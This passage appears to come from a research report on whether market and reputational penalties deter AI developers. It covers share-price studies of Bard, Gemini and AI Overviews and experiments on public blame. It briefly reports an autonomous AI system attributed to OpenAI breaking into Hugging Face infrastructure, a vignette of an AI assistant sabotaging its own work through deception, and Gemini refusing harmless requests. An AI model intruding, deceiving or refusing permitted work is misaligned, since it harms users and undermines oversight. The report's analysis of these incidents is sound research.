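√(1 + (n − 1) × r̄)

The average correlation in the data was only 0.012. For the 48 companies where all the corrections were possible, the divisor is about 1.25. Even a very weak correlation between companies can therefore make a convincing result doubtful.

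The adjustment for correlation may be too strict, since it makes most sense when companies suffer incidents on the same day, and these incidents were spread over nearly nine years. But the result would have been doubtful even without it, because the greater volatility around the news had a larger effect. In one calculation, allowing for correlation moved the t-statistic from −2.6 to −2.1, and allowing for volatility as well moved it to −1.2.

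Maréchal and colleagues show that earlier researchers were probably too sure that cyberattacks cost companies money. They have not shown that the attacks cost nothing, because their best estimate is still a loss of almost 1 per cent, and their test could easily miss a real loss of that size.

Data breaches were a partial exception, with an average loss of 1.3 per cent, or $1.9 billion. The largest companies again raised the average considerably, and the median loss was only $105 million. The evidence is moderate at best. The researchers compared eleven types of incident, and at the lenient threshold they used in one version, about one of the eleven would appear significant by chance. The finding has some support from a 2003 study, cited by Maréchal and colleagues, that found significant losses only when intruders reached confidential data. It also fits the pattern in the British cases, because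 a breach of customers' data gives them an obvious reason to leave.

The study also reports an average loss of 5.2 per cent in the health sector. That estimate deserves less weight because it was not statistically significant on its own and technology companies made up most of the sample.

### Failures of AI

There is much less direct evidence on AI. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value, and small companies lost proportionally more than large ones. More recent failures had a greater effect. Investors may have begun to take such failures more seriously, but it is equally possible that the failures had become worse or that AI had become a larger part of the business.

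Failures of accuracy cost the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This is roughly what the research on third-party harm would predict. A customer who receives wrong answers has a direct reason to leave, while the people an unfair hiring system rejects are usually not customers of the company that uses it. The order is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that reputation will make AI safer, because a company that paid attention only to its share price would spend money on accuracy before safety. However, the 120 events average only 30 per type, so a few more cases could change the ranking.

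In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a much larger average abnormal loss of 21 per cent after AI incidents at five American banks and financial firms. That is close to the fall in share price when investors first learn of accounting fraud, and more than twenty times the typical estimate for a cyberattack.

Five companies are far too few to support such a figure. Four falls of 5 per cent and one of 85 per cent would produce the same average, though the typical company lost only 5 per cent. With so few cases, it is also hard to separate the effect of an incident from whatever else was happening to a company at the time. Durongkadej and colleagues found that firms with AI incidents had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other firms. The incidents may have caused these problems, but companies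 already in trouble may also manage their AI badly, and their shares may fall further on any bad news.

Both studies also mainly cover companies that use AI, rather than frontier developers. A fall in a bank's share price after its chatbot fails does not show how much the developer that supplied the model lost. The bank can also change suppliers or drop the chatbot and continue lending, whereas a developer cannot so easily drop a model that is its main product.

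If large companies lose proportionally less, as Song and colleagues found, Google's parent Alphabet may lose little from an incident that would seriously damage a small firm. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when these two studies appeared, so nobody could have measured their abnormal returns. A private company is revalued when it raises money or when insiders sell shares. That may happen months after an incident, and the new valuation may also reflect much other news.

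### When AI news moves the index

Another problem in studying listed AI companies is that news about one often changes the value of the others. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) explain how this can distort an event study in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*. All three work at Brattle, an economics consultancy that provides evidence for lawsuits, among other services. Experts in such cases often compare a company's share price with an index of its industry as well as with the whole market, which works only if news about the company has not moved the index.

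An event at one company sometimes moves its rivals' shares, which distorts estimates that use an industry index as the benchmark. When Intel announced serious delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, its shares fell sharply while those of its rival AMD rose. AMD's rise would have lifted any index that included it, so a study using that index would predict too high a return for Intel that day and exaggerate its abnormal loss. When regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, the shares of Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose as well. A study using an index that included Eli Lilly would therefore understate Biogen's abnormal gain.

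Measuring a developer's share-price loss against an index of AI companies could overstate or understate the loss, because an AI incident can also move the index. Suppose a developer's shares fall by 5 per cent after an incident, and they normally move one for one with an index that would otherwise have stayed flat. If investors expect customers to move to rivals and the index rises by 1 per cent, the measured loss is 6 per cent. If the incident damages trust in the whole industry and the index falls by 2 per cent, the measured loss is only 3 per cent. Greater damage to the industry's reputation therefore makes the developer's own loss look smaller.

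The effects can also reach companies outside the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic released a tool for legal work such as reviewing documents, and shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. This was a product launch rather than an accident, but an index of software or publishing companies would have been a poor benchmark that day.

Johannesson and colleagues suggest several checks, such as removing the affected rivals from the index, using only the broad market as a benchmark, or following prices within the day. Even a broad index is an imperfect benchmark when a few AI companies make up a large part of it. If a company that makes up 6 per cent of an index falls by 5 per cent, that alone lowers the index by 0.3 per cent.

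Reporting the results against both benchmarks can be useful. If the developer's shares in the example fall by 5 per cent relative to the broad market but by only 3 per cent relative to its industry, investors have marked down its rivals too. The 3 per cent fall shows how much more they marked down this developer than its rivals, but the 5 per cent fall is the better measure of deterrence because the developer's shareholders bear all of it.

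## Alphabet after the Bard error and the Gemini image pause

Of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only Google was part of a listed company in 2023 and 2024. Its parent, Alphabet, twice lost close to $100 billion in market value within days of an embarrassing AI failure. It is unclear what investors were reacting to, or whether the losses made Google more careful.

### The Bard advertisement

Google announced Bard, its answer to OpenAI's ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023 and advertised it with a short animation on Twitter. The animation showed a question about which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard's answer included the false claim that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken the first such pictures in 2004 with the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope.

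Reuters says it was the first to report the mistake, shortly before Google presented its AI plans in Paris that Wednesday (*Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer*, The EastAfrican, 2023). Astrophysicists also corrected the advertisement in replies on Twitter. They pointed out that an ordinary Google search gave the right answer (*Google fumbles Bard AI with a glaring error*, Windows Central).

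Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9 per cent during Wednesday's trading and closed 7.7 per cent down, a loss of about $100 billion. Trading volume was nearly three times its 50-day average. The shares kept falling for two more days, which the well-known $100 billion figure does not include. MarketBeat gives closing prices of $99.37 on Wednesday, $95.01 on Thursday and $94.57 on Friday, which implies a total fall of 12 per cent from Tuesday's close of about $107.64.

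The wider market explains little of this. On the Wednesday, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 1.1 per cent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq by 1.7 per cent, as Valetkevitch (2023) reported for Reuters. If Alphabet normally moves one for one with the S&P 500, its abnormal return was about −6.6 per cent, at least seven times the average that Maréchal and colleagues found over three days after a cyberattack. Alphabet's own sector, communication services, fell by 4.1 per cent, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Wall St falls after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink*. Alphabet fell only 3.6 points more than the sector, but its own fall accounted for part of the sector's.

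The University of Maryland's *2023 YTD percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks* (2023) for 4 February and its later editions for 11 February, 4 March, 15 April and 29 April allow longer comparisons. Each list appeared on a Saturday and gives returns for the year up to the previous day's close. The table converts these into percentage changes since Friday 3 February, the last Friday before the error.

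| Period | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February alone | −7.7 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| 3 to 10 February | −9.8 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| 3 February to 3 March | −10.7 | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| 3 February to 14 April | +3.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| 3 February to 28 April | +2.4 | +0.8 | +1.8 |

After about a month, the shares had recovered none of their loss. Their highest daily price in March was $105.81, according to Options Analysis Suite's *GOOGL Options History* (2023). They first regained their pre-error level on 6 April, eight weeks after the error, at about $108.37, but fell below it on the next trading day. At the end of April the same source listed them at $107.05, within 1 per cent of their price on the eve of the error.

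The damage may have persisted even though Alphabet's share price recovered, since unrelated good news could have offset it. But if investors in February expected a permanent loss of 12 per cent of Alphabet's profits, most of them had either changed their minds by April or found other reasons to buy.

The error was not the only possible explanation for the fall. On Tuesday 7 February, Microsoft had announced that a version of its search engine Bing with ChatGPT's functions was already open to the public. At its presentation the next day, Google did not say how or when Bard would become part of its own search engine. Reuters attributed the fall to both the wrong answer and an event that "failed to dazzle". Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, said that Google had been slow to put AI into search, then rushed its announcement to catch up and made an embarrassing mistake. The report of the error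 and the presentation came too close together to separate their effects using daily prices.

The size of the loss favours the competitive explanation. In February 2023, Bard had no revenue and was not yet open to the public. Even if its error about astronomy had driven away every future user, it is hard to see how that alone could have cost $100 billion. Investors must have been worried about Google's search business, which funded nearly everything else.

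### The Gemini image pause

By February 2024 Google had renamed its chatbot Gemini and added a feature that could draw people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were soon sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that many complained that Gemini apparently refused to draw white people. Google switched the feature off on 22 February, three weeks after launching it.

Prabhakar Raghavan, Google's senior vice president in charge of search and advertising, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He described two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce only one ethnicity, but it had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless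 requests.

Google had done some of this tuning to avoid what Raghavan called the "traps" of earlier image generators, such as sexual or violent pictures and depictions of real people. Past embarrassments in the industry had evidently led Google to take precautions, which is a form of deterrence, but they had also made it less alert to the risk of overcorrecting.

The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff on Tuesday 27 February that the responses were "completely unacceptable". According to NPR (2024), he promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. SiliconANGLE (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the feature had gone through several internal reviews, but that Google had not tested all the ways it might produce unexpected results.

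Alphabet's share price rose by about 1 per cent on the day of the pause and stayed flat on the day of Raghavan's apology, according to the daily prices in Options Analysis Suite's *GOOG Options History* (2024). It did not fall until Monday 26 February, when it dropped by 4.5 per cent, its second-steepest daily loss in a year, according to Greek Reporter (2024). Within a week of the pause, the company had lost $96.9 billion, or 5.4 per cent, of its market value, while the S&P 500 had fallen by 0.3 per cent, according to Dow Jones data cited in Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*.

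Investors had known about the pictures and the pause for two trading days before they sold. They may have sold then because the story grew over the weekend, as critics moved on to Gemini's written answers, including one that did not settle whether Elon Musk or Adolf Hitler had had the worse effect on the world. Faulty text was a bigger commercial threat than faulty pictures because Google wanted to put written AI answers into search. In Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings*, the analyst Ben Reitzes of Melius Research warned that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI", which would give competitors an opening.

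This loss did not last either. By 9 April Alphabet was trading above $155, according to YCharts' *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL)* (2024), compared with about $145 before the fall. The two prices are for different share classes, but these trade within a few dollars of each other.

### AI Overviews

Google was embarrassed again three months later, in May 2024, when it released AI Overviews, written summaries above the ordinary search results, to everyone in the United States. Users found summaries that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. In its post *AI Overviews*, Google traced the advice about rocks to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, and the advice about glue to a discussion forum. Google also said that many of the worst screenshots were fake.

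Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It stopped showing summaries for many nonsensical questions, used less satire and forum material, and restricted summaries on some health questions. It reported that fewer than one in seven million unique queries with a summary had produced content that broke its rules. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it does not measure how often the summaries were wrong. The scandal cannot explain all of Google's caution, because 9to5Google (2024) had already observed on 19 May that the summaries seemed less common than in the previous year's trial.

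### What Google changed

Google responded to all three incidents, but some of its responses had little to do with safety.

| Incident | Change | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | Outside testers try the chatbot before release | Lower risk, but probably planned already |
| Bard | Public release in March 2023 as an "experiment" | Faster release and less embarrassment |
| Gemini | No pictures of people for six months | Lower risk and less embarrassment |
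| Gemini | More red-teaming and standard launch requirements | Lower risk, if staff enforced them |
| Gemini | Model-building teams combined in April 2024 | Faster release |
| AI Overviews | Fewer summaries and stricter choice of sources | Lower risk and less embarrassment |

After the Bard error, a Google spokesperson said the company was starting its Trusted Tester programme that week, which would combine outside feedback with internal tests. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, lists the programme as a longer-term change. But it was probably part of the launch plan, since a company can hardly design such a programme in a day. Google also asked employees to correct bad answers by hand, according to a blog of the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University.

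Events inside Google over the next few weeks are the best evidence against the idea that reputational damage disciplines developers. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Employees who tried Bard before its release found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its scuba-diving advice could kill. In February one of them posted a message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, asking colleagues not to launch it. In March members of the team that reviewed AI risks concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google released Bard shortly afterwards.

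Gennai disputed part of this account. She said she had added further risks to the team's list and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees also thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Still, only weeks after losing $100 billion in market value in a day, Google released the same product against its own reviewers' advice.

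Employees said that Google's leaders had settled on the word "experiment" in December 2022, after ChatGPT's success but before the Bard error, because they believed the public would forgive the faults of a product with that label. At around the same time, Gennai told her team that a score of 80 or 85 per cent on fairness might be enough for a launch, though child safety still required 100 per cent. Google was therefore already expecting embarrassment, and part of its plan was to limit the resulting damage.

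Google had done something similar before. In 2015, Google Photos tagged a Black programmer and his friend as gorillas. Google admitted in 2018 that it had never repaired the technology behind the mistake, according to Insurance Journal. Instead, it had stopped searches for "gorilla", "chimp" or "monkey" from returning pictures. This prevented the same insult from recurring but left other mistakes of that kind possible.

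The Gemini image pause led to a more convincing correction. Google first said it would bring the feature back within a few weeks, but it didn't restore pictures of people until late August 2024, starting with paying subscribers and using a newer image model. It ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of children, and very violent or sexual scenes. Six months is a long time to withhold a popular feature in this industry, and Google presumably lost some users to rivals that still had it. The limits also protect people who don't use Gemini, but the outcry in February was about history and race, so they probably come more from Google's existing worries about fake pictures of real people than from the scandal.

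In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told staff that the reorganisation of April 2024 would "improve velocity and execution". Google brought all its model-building teams together in its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, and moved some of its Responsible AI staff there to work closer to the people building the models. It was also standardising launch requirements and spending more on red-teaming. These last two changes are the most likely to have resulted from the reputational damage, because Pichai had promised them in February, during the scandal. They could also matter in practice, since Bloomberg had reported a year earlier that most ethics reviews of Google's products were voluntary.

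Combining the teams is weaker evidence, because Google also reorganises without a scandal. Later in 2024 it moved the team behind the Gemini app into DeepMind. Peers described that move in *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw* as a way to compete better with OpenAI. In the summer of 2026 Google gave new roles to DeepMind's leaders, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu. Pichai and Hassabis presented this in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* as a step forward from a strong position, with more than 950 million people using the Gemini app each month. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google generally responds to a seriously underperforming product with a huge reorganisation. Reuters' *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* also described commercial pressure, including past disagreements over projects that might have brought in revenue. If a weak model and a public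 scandal both lead to a reorganisation, then a reorganisation after a scandal is weak evidence that the scandal made anyone more careful.

### Carelessness or falling behind

If investors punish carelessness, clear evidence of it should lower the share price. The Bloomberg investigation of April 2023, which revealed that Google had released Bard over its reviewers' objections, provides a rough test. Alphabet's shares rose by 0.7 per cent between 18 and 21 April. This is only one event, and ordinary daily price movements could easily hide a loss of 1 per cent. But the revelation was much worse than a mistake about a telescope, and the shares did not fall anywhere near as much as they had in February.

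News that Google was moving faster on AI had a much larger effect. At its conference on 10 May 2023, Google announced a more conversational search engine and made Bard available to many more people. The shares rose 12 per cent in less than a week, adding $160 billion in value and catching up with Apple and Microsoft for the year, according to Wittenstein (2023), in *Alphabet defies its doubters and adds $115 billion in value*. One portfolio manager said the announcements put Alphabet "more solidly in the winner camp". One analyst still worried about "AI risks", but meant the risk that chatbots would take business from Google's search engine.

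The best argument that investors were reacting to the error, rather than to competition from Bing, is the timing. Microsoft showed the new Bing on 7 February, but Alphabet's shares reached $108.18 that day, their highest price of the month. They fell sharply only the next day, after Reuters had reported the error. Investors who feared only Bing could have sold on the 7th. The Gemini case is stronger evidence, because the shares fell after a week of criticism of Google's product, and no rival had a comparable launch that would explain the fall.

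Investors did not always want Google to move faster, either. In June 2023, analysts at UBS and Bernstein downgraded Alphabet's shares. UBS worried that AI would disrupt Google's profitable search advertising and that spending on AI would reduce margins (Fortune, 2023). Both worries were about how the AI race would affect Alphabet's profits and had little to do with safety.

The two explanations also overlap, because search engines compete on reliability and a company that makes careless mistakes in public will fall behind. Reitzes's warning about Gemini fits this pattern, and the loss he feared would be an ordinary reputational penalty. Fear of falling behind seems to explain the Bard case better, since the shares recovered most strongly when Google released more AI. The evidence for Gemini is more balanced. In both cases, investors worried that wrong or ridiculous answers might drive customers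 away. Nobody had been injured, and a developer that wanted to avoid a similar fall in its share price would have much more reason to check its advertisements than to protect third parties.

Two large falls at one company show that investors do not always ignore AI failures, but not how large the penalty usually is. People remember Bard and Gemini partly because the losses were so large, while incidents that did not move the share price attracted no headlines about billions of dollars. Alphabet's share price was also quite volatile. It typically moved about 2 per cent a day in the weeks before the Gemini fall, so the drop on 26 February was a little more than twice the normal size. Unrelated news can cause a fall like that once or twice a year.

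Alphabet is also unusual among frontier developers because its search advertising could keep funding AI through repeated scandals. A developer that earns nearly all its money from AI has little other revenue to fall back on, so a similar loss of trust could threaten its ability to pay for its next model.

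## Experiments and surveys on whom people blame when AI fails

Investors could easily blame Google for the Bard error because Google had made both the chatbot and the advertisement. Other failures are harder to attribute, since a bank's chatbot may run on another company's model, a stranger may have misused it, and readers may remember only that "an AI" went wrong. To study whom people blame, researchers have given participants short news stories, often invented, and then asked what they think of the company or of AI.

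### Whether people forgive a program's mistakes

In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) had 403 people recruited online read about an investment firm. Some read that the firm had lost clients' money because of a faulty program, and others that it had done so because of a manager's mistake. The rest read only that the firm used programs to reduce risk, or that it used employees to do so. Everyone then rated the firm on scales such as bad to good.

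Without an error, the firm scored 5.55 if it used programs and 5.31 if it used employees, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After an error it scored 4.55 if a program was at fault and 3.63 if a person was. The program's mistake therefore cost the firm 1.00 point and the person's mistake 1.68. (The paper reports no significant overall effect of the error, but that is probably a slip, since drops this large in a sample this size are very unlikely to be chance.)

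The gap between the average answers about the program's error and the person's is about 0.55 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In another experiment, the leniency also affected how much people donated. The 157 participants read that an electronics company had run a charity appeal with a slogan about "the Chinese Virus", then apologised. They could donate part of their $1.50 payment through the company. They gave an average of 21 cents if told that a program had designed the appeal and 8 cents if told that managers had.

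Srinivasan and Abi think people are lenient because they see a program as less able to form intentions, and so as less responsible. They tested this with 251 people who read about a recall of Fiat Chrysler cars. Participants rated the program lower on both counts, but these ratings explained only part of the difference in their opinions of the brand.

The leniency disappeared when the program seemed more human. The table shows average ratings of the company (higher is better) and Cohen's d, calculated from the published averages. A positive d means people were more lenient towards the program.

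| What went wrong | Participants | Program erred | Person erred | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses, unnamed program | 372 in all | 4.25 | 3.63 | 0.34 |
| Investment losses, program called Charles | | 3.74 | 3.63 | 0.06 |
| Offensive tweets, ordinary program | 310 in all | 4.76 | 4.20 | 0.36 |
| Offensive tweets, program that learns from data | | 4.21 | 4.20 | 0.01 |
| Unsuitable clothes, customer not consulted | 328 in all | 3.82 | 3.37 | 0.41 |
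| Unsuitable clothes, chosen together with customer | | 3.41 | 3.48 | −0.07 |
| University admissions, test scores | 400 in all | 4.46 | 3.99 | 0.30 |
| University admissions, judging personality | | 3.76 | 4.28 | −0.31 |
| Car defect, firm promises more technological supervision | 368 in all | 4.71 | 4.15 | 0.34 |
| Car defect, firm promises more human supervision | | 4.13 | 4.63 | −0.31 |

The leniency disappeared when the program had a name, could learn or talked with the customer. People judged the company more harshly for a program's mistake than for a person's only when the program had judged people's personalities or the company promised more human supervision. Modern chatbots usually have names, learn from data, hold conversations and answer questions that call for judgement. If these results carry over, people will blame a developer for its chatbot's mistakes about as much as for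 its employees'. But the experiments predate ChatGPT, and they measured opinions within minutes of reading a story, so they cannot show how long the damage lasts.

In *Sorry, Siri* (Brooks), Srinivasan advises companies that give a program a name and a personality to watch more closely for errors. If a company followed this advice because it feared for its brand, that would be an example of deterrence.

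Participants rated a company worse when it responded to a program's error by promising more human supervision than when it promised more technology. Srinivasan suggests that companies using human supervision may be wiser not to publicise it. They could still supervise their systems quietly, but they would get no credit for it. The experiment had no group that read about a company making no promise, so the ratings may differ because the promise of technology helped the company, even if the promise of supervision did not hurt it.

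People may also punish developers most for errors that are not the most serious. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces a summary of experiments in which people took an AI's failure at tasks humans find easy as stronger evidence of poor overall performance than it was. Advice to put glue on pizza could therefore hurt a developer more than a subtle mistake about a drug dose, and a developer that cared only about its reputation would correct the pizza advice first.

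### The company that made the model and the company that used it

Most of the companies in these experiments used AI rather than developing it, and participants thought less of the university and the clothes shop without learning who had written the software. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) cites other studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them. It also describes an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about a risky decision by a person, an AI or a corporation. When the decision caused harm, participants blamed the AI least. Stuart and Kneer argue that people then look for someone else to hold responsible, such as the AI's human creator.

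A real case suggests that much of the blame falls on the company that customers deal with. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes how the American retailer Best Buy hired a firm, The Retail Equation, to score customers' shopping behaviour and limit their returns. The algorithm wrongly banned many customers from returning goods, which alienated customers and led to a class action against Best Buy and other companies that had automated their refunds.

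None of these experiments had participants divide the blame between the developer of an AI system and the company using it. That division hardly matters for ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, because the developer sells the chatbot under its own brand, but it matters more when a developer supplies a model to other businesses. Even if the public blames only the business, the business knows whose model failed, so the developer can lose customers over an incident that never damages its public reputation.

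When someone misuses a model, people may blame the user. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity, though 73 per cent were also concerned about human survival. People who worry about misuse may still blame the developer for weak safeguards, but the developer can blame the user.

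### From one AI to all AI

Longoni and colleagues tested whether one AI's failure lowers people's expectations of other AI systems. They ran thirteen experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly on government services. In one, 205 people read a news story about an error that had cut a disabled woman's home care in Arkansas from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the error, and half read that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely a different algorithm or person in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

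The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36). The gap was almost the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 people who read about social security payments (d = 0.35) and among 202 people with a background in technology who read about accusations of fraud (d = 0.34).

Participants in these experiments may have expected algorithms to make more mistakes all along. Longoni and her co-authors dealt with this partly by telling participants in later experiments that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations were wrong on average. They also asked 502 people how alike they thought algorithms, or people, doing such work were. Participants saw algorithms as much more alike than people (d = 0.96), and this statistically accounted for most of the difference in how far they generalised. Knowledge of AI, measured with a sixteen-question test, made no difference.

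An experiment with 403 people supports the same explanation. When the story did not mention how varied algorithms are, participants rated another algorithm's chance of error at 5.28 and another person's at 4.39. When it stressed that the members of the group had little in common, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45. If the gap came from a general dislike of algorithms, this reminder should not have narrowed it.

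Generalising also affected what people said they would do. Among 201 parents, those who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for family benefits than those who had read about a person's failure (d = 0.55). This resembles customers withdrawing from a system that has done nothing wrong, although the parents only stated an intention in a survey and did not have to act on it.

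Longoni and colleagues found that human oversight removed the effect, but in Srinivasan and Abi's experiment, a promise of human supervision lowered people's opinion of the brand. Both results could be true if having a human in charge makes people blame a failure on one company instead of on AI in general. That would help discipline the company responsible, but it would also give companies a reason to keep quiet about their oversight. This explanation is only a guess because the experiments differ so much.

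Manoli and colleagues studied judgements of morality rather than competence. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its late work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and such assistants in general, were to act immorally.

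The misconduct raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 and the rating of human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant. People therefore generalised from one bad human assistant too, which only partly agrees with Longoni's findings.

A second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked how prone all AIs and all humans are to immorality. One AI's misconduct raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61 (d of about 0.8), while one human's misconduct barely changed the rating for humans in general, from 4.05 to 4.15. However, "all humans" is a very broad comparison group, and people already have firm views about it. Even after the misconduct, people thought AIs less prone to immorality than humans, so the double standard is in how quickly they change their minds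 about AI.

These findings don't show that people cannot tell OpenAI from Google, because the stories in Longoni's and Manoli's main experiments named no developer. People who know only that a system is an AI have little choice but to judge it by other AIs.

The evidence on brands is more favourable to reputational discipline. In another experiment by Longoni and colleagues, 299 people read about benefits miscalculated by an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants then rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail, with averages of 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. The gap between algorithms and brands was fairly large (d = 0.71). However, participants assumed that people were behind the brand's mistake, so the experiment did not test how people judge one AI company after another fails.

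Earlier research on fast food, which Longoni and her co-authors cite, found that a scandal spreads to competitors when either the company or the fault is typical of the industry. For example, a scandal about Burger King's meat could hurt Wendy's. By that reasoning, one chatbot's false answers would damage every chatbot's reputation, because people know that all chatbots make things up. A fault that looks peculiar to one developer should damage only that developer's reputation.

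### How shared blame divides the cost

Manoli's ratings give a rough estimate of how much a careless developer might damage its rivals' reputations. When the AI called Ezal misbehaved, its rating for immorality rose by 2.79 points and the rating of AIs in general rose by 1.10, or 39 per cent as much. In the chatbot experiment the figure was 63 per cent, perhaps because chatbots seem more alike than AIs in general do.

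If an incident did each of three rivals 39 per cent as much damage as it did the careless developer, the careless developer would bear 46 per cent of the total. At 63 per cent, it would bear only 35 per cent. Both proportions are probably nearer the upper end of what rivals would suffer, because they come from moral ratings rather than lost sales, and real customers know more about the companies than these participants knew about Ezal.

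The careless developer's own loss is also smaller, because customers have less reason to switch when its rivals look worse too. If the number of customers who leave depends on the gap between the companies, the loss is 61 per cent of what it would otherwise be in one case and 37 per cent in the other. In the earlier economic example, a permanent loss of 4 per cent of margin was enough to make care worthwhile. An incident that would have cost 5 per cent of margin would now cost about 3 per cent or 1.9 per cent, too little to deter the developer. The loss from customers who give up AI altogether does not shrink, because they leave however the rivals look.

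A careful developer might respond by advertising how it differs from its rivals, since Longoni's participants stopped generalising once they read that algorithms vary. Or it might support rules that bind every developer. The public would probably approve of such rules, as 86 per cent of Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

### Distrust in the polls

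Public opinion has become more negative about AI as a whole. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 American adults. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. For the first time, more than half of people under 30 were also more concerned than excited.

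Other polls have found similar levels of distrust. In Pew figures reported by The Next Web (2026), 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67 per cent doubted that the government could regulate it effectively. In a Gallup poll described by Harici (2026), 31 per cent did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly, and that distrust had grown for the first time since the poll began. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

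Incidents are only one possible cause of distrust. In the June survey, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades and only 5 per cent expected it to add any. A developer could prevent every accident and still lose the trust of people who fear for their work, so that part of the distrust gives no company a reason to test its models for longer.

Most of these questions also concern AI or its makers as a group. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked Americans to rate all those leaders together. The answers cannot show whether an incident at xAI hurt xAI's reputation more than Anthropic's.

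People's trust in AI varies with how a business uses it. In another YouGov survey, 19 per cent of Americans trusted AI in financial services and 48 per cent did not, a balance of −29 points. The balance for the technology sector was −4. A bank may therefore face suspicion over its chatbot no matter which developer supplied the model.

News coverage shows how blame can reach a developer and its industry at once. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. In *AI Reputation in Media*, Doglu (2026) describes an analysis by the media-measurement firm CARMA of 3,481 articles published between July and September in 500 leading outlets across 44 markets. CARMA found that coverage of the break-in broadened from cybersecurity to AI escaping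 human control, even though OpenAI's role was already public.

Positive articles about AI fell from 47 per cent in the first half of the year to 32 per cent in those three months. But balanced articles rose from 12 to 32 per cent, so the remaining share fell from 41 to 36 per cent. Journalists had become less enthusiastic but not uniformly hostile. Their articles are also a poor measure of what readers think.

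In November, *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) presented the OpenAI break-in, a scandal around the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a lower projected valuation for Anthropic as parts of one collapse of trust in AI. The industry's bad reputation may have lowered Anthropic's projected valuation, but investors also doubted that spending on AI would pay off, so the lower figure is weak evidence of shared blame.

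Distrust of AI has grown as more people have used it. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, when Pew recorded the lower level of concern. By 2026, 44 per cent of American adults had used it, compared with 24 per cent for Gemini, 8 per cent for Grok and 6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude, according to Pew figures reported in The Next Web. Few people can have compared the developers' products for themselves, so people are more likely to judge the less familiar ones by what they know of ChatGPT or of AI in general.

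Many people who use AI distrust it. In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 63 per cent of Americans had used AI and 58 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. At least 21 per cent must therefore be in both groups, which is a third of those who had used AI. Some of them may check its answers carefully or use it only for unimportant tasks, but they would still appear as customers in a developer's sales figures.

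## Grok in 2025 and 2026: the incidents, the regulators and xAI's changes

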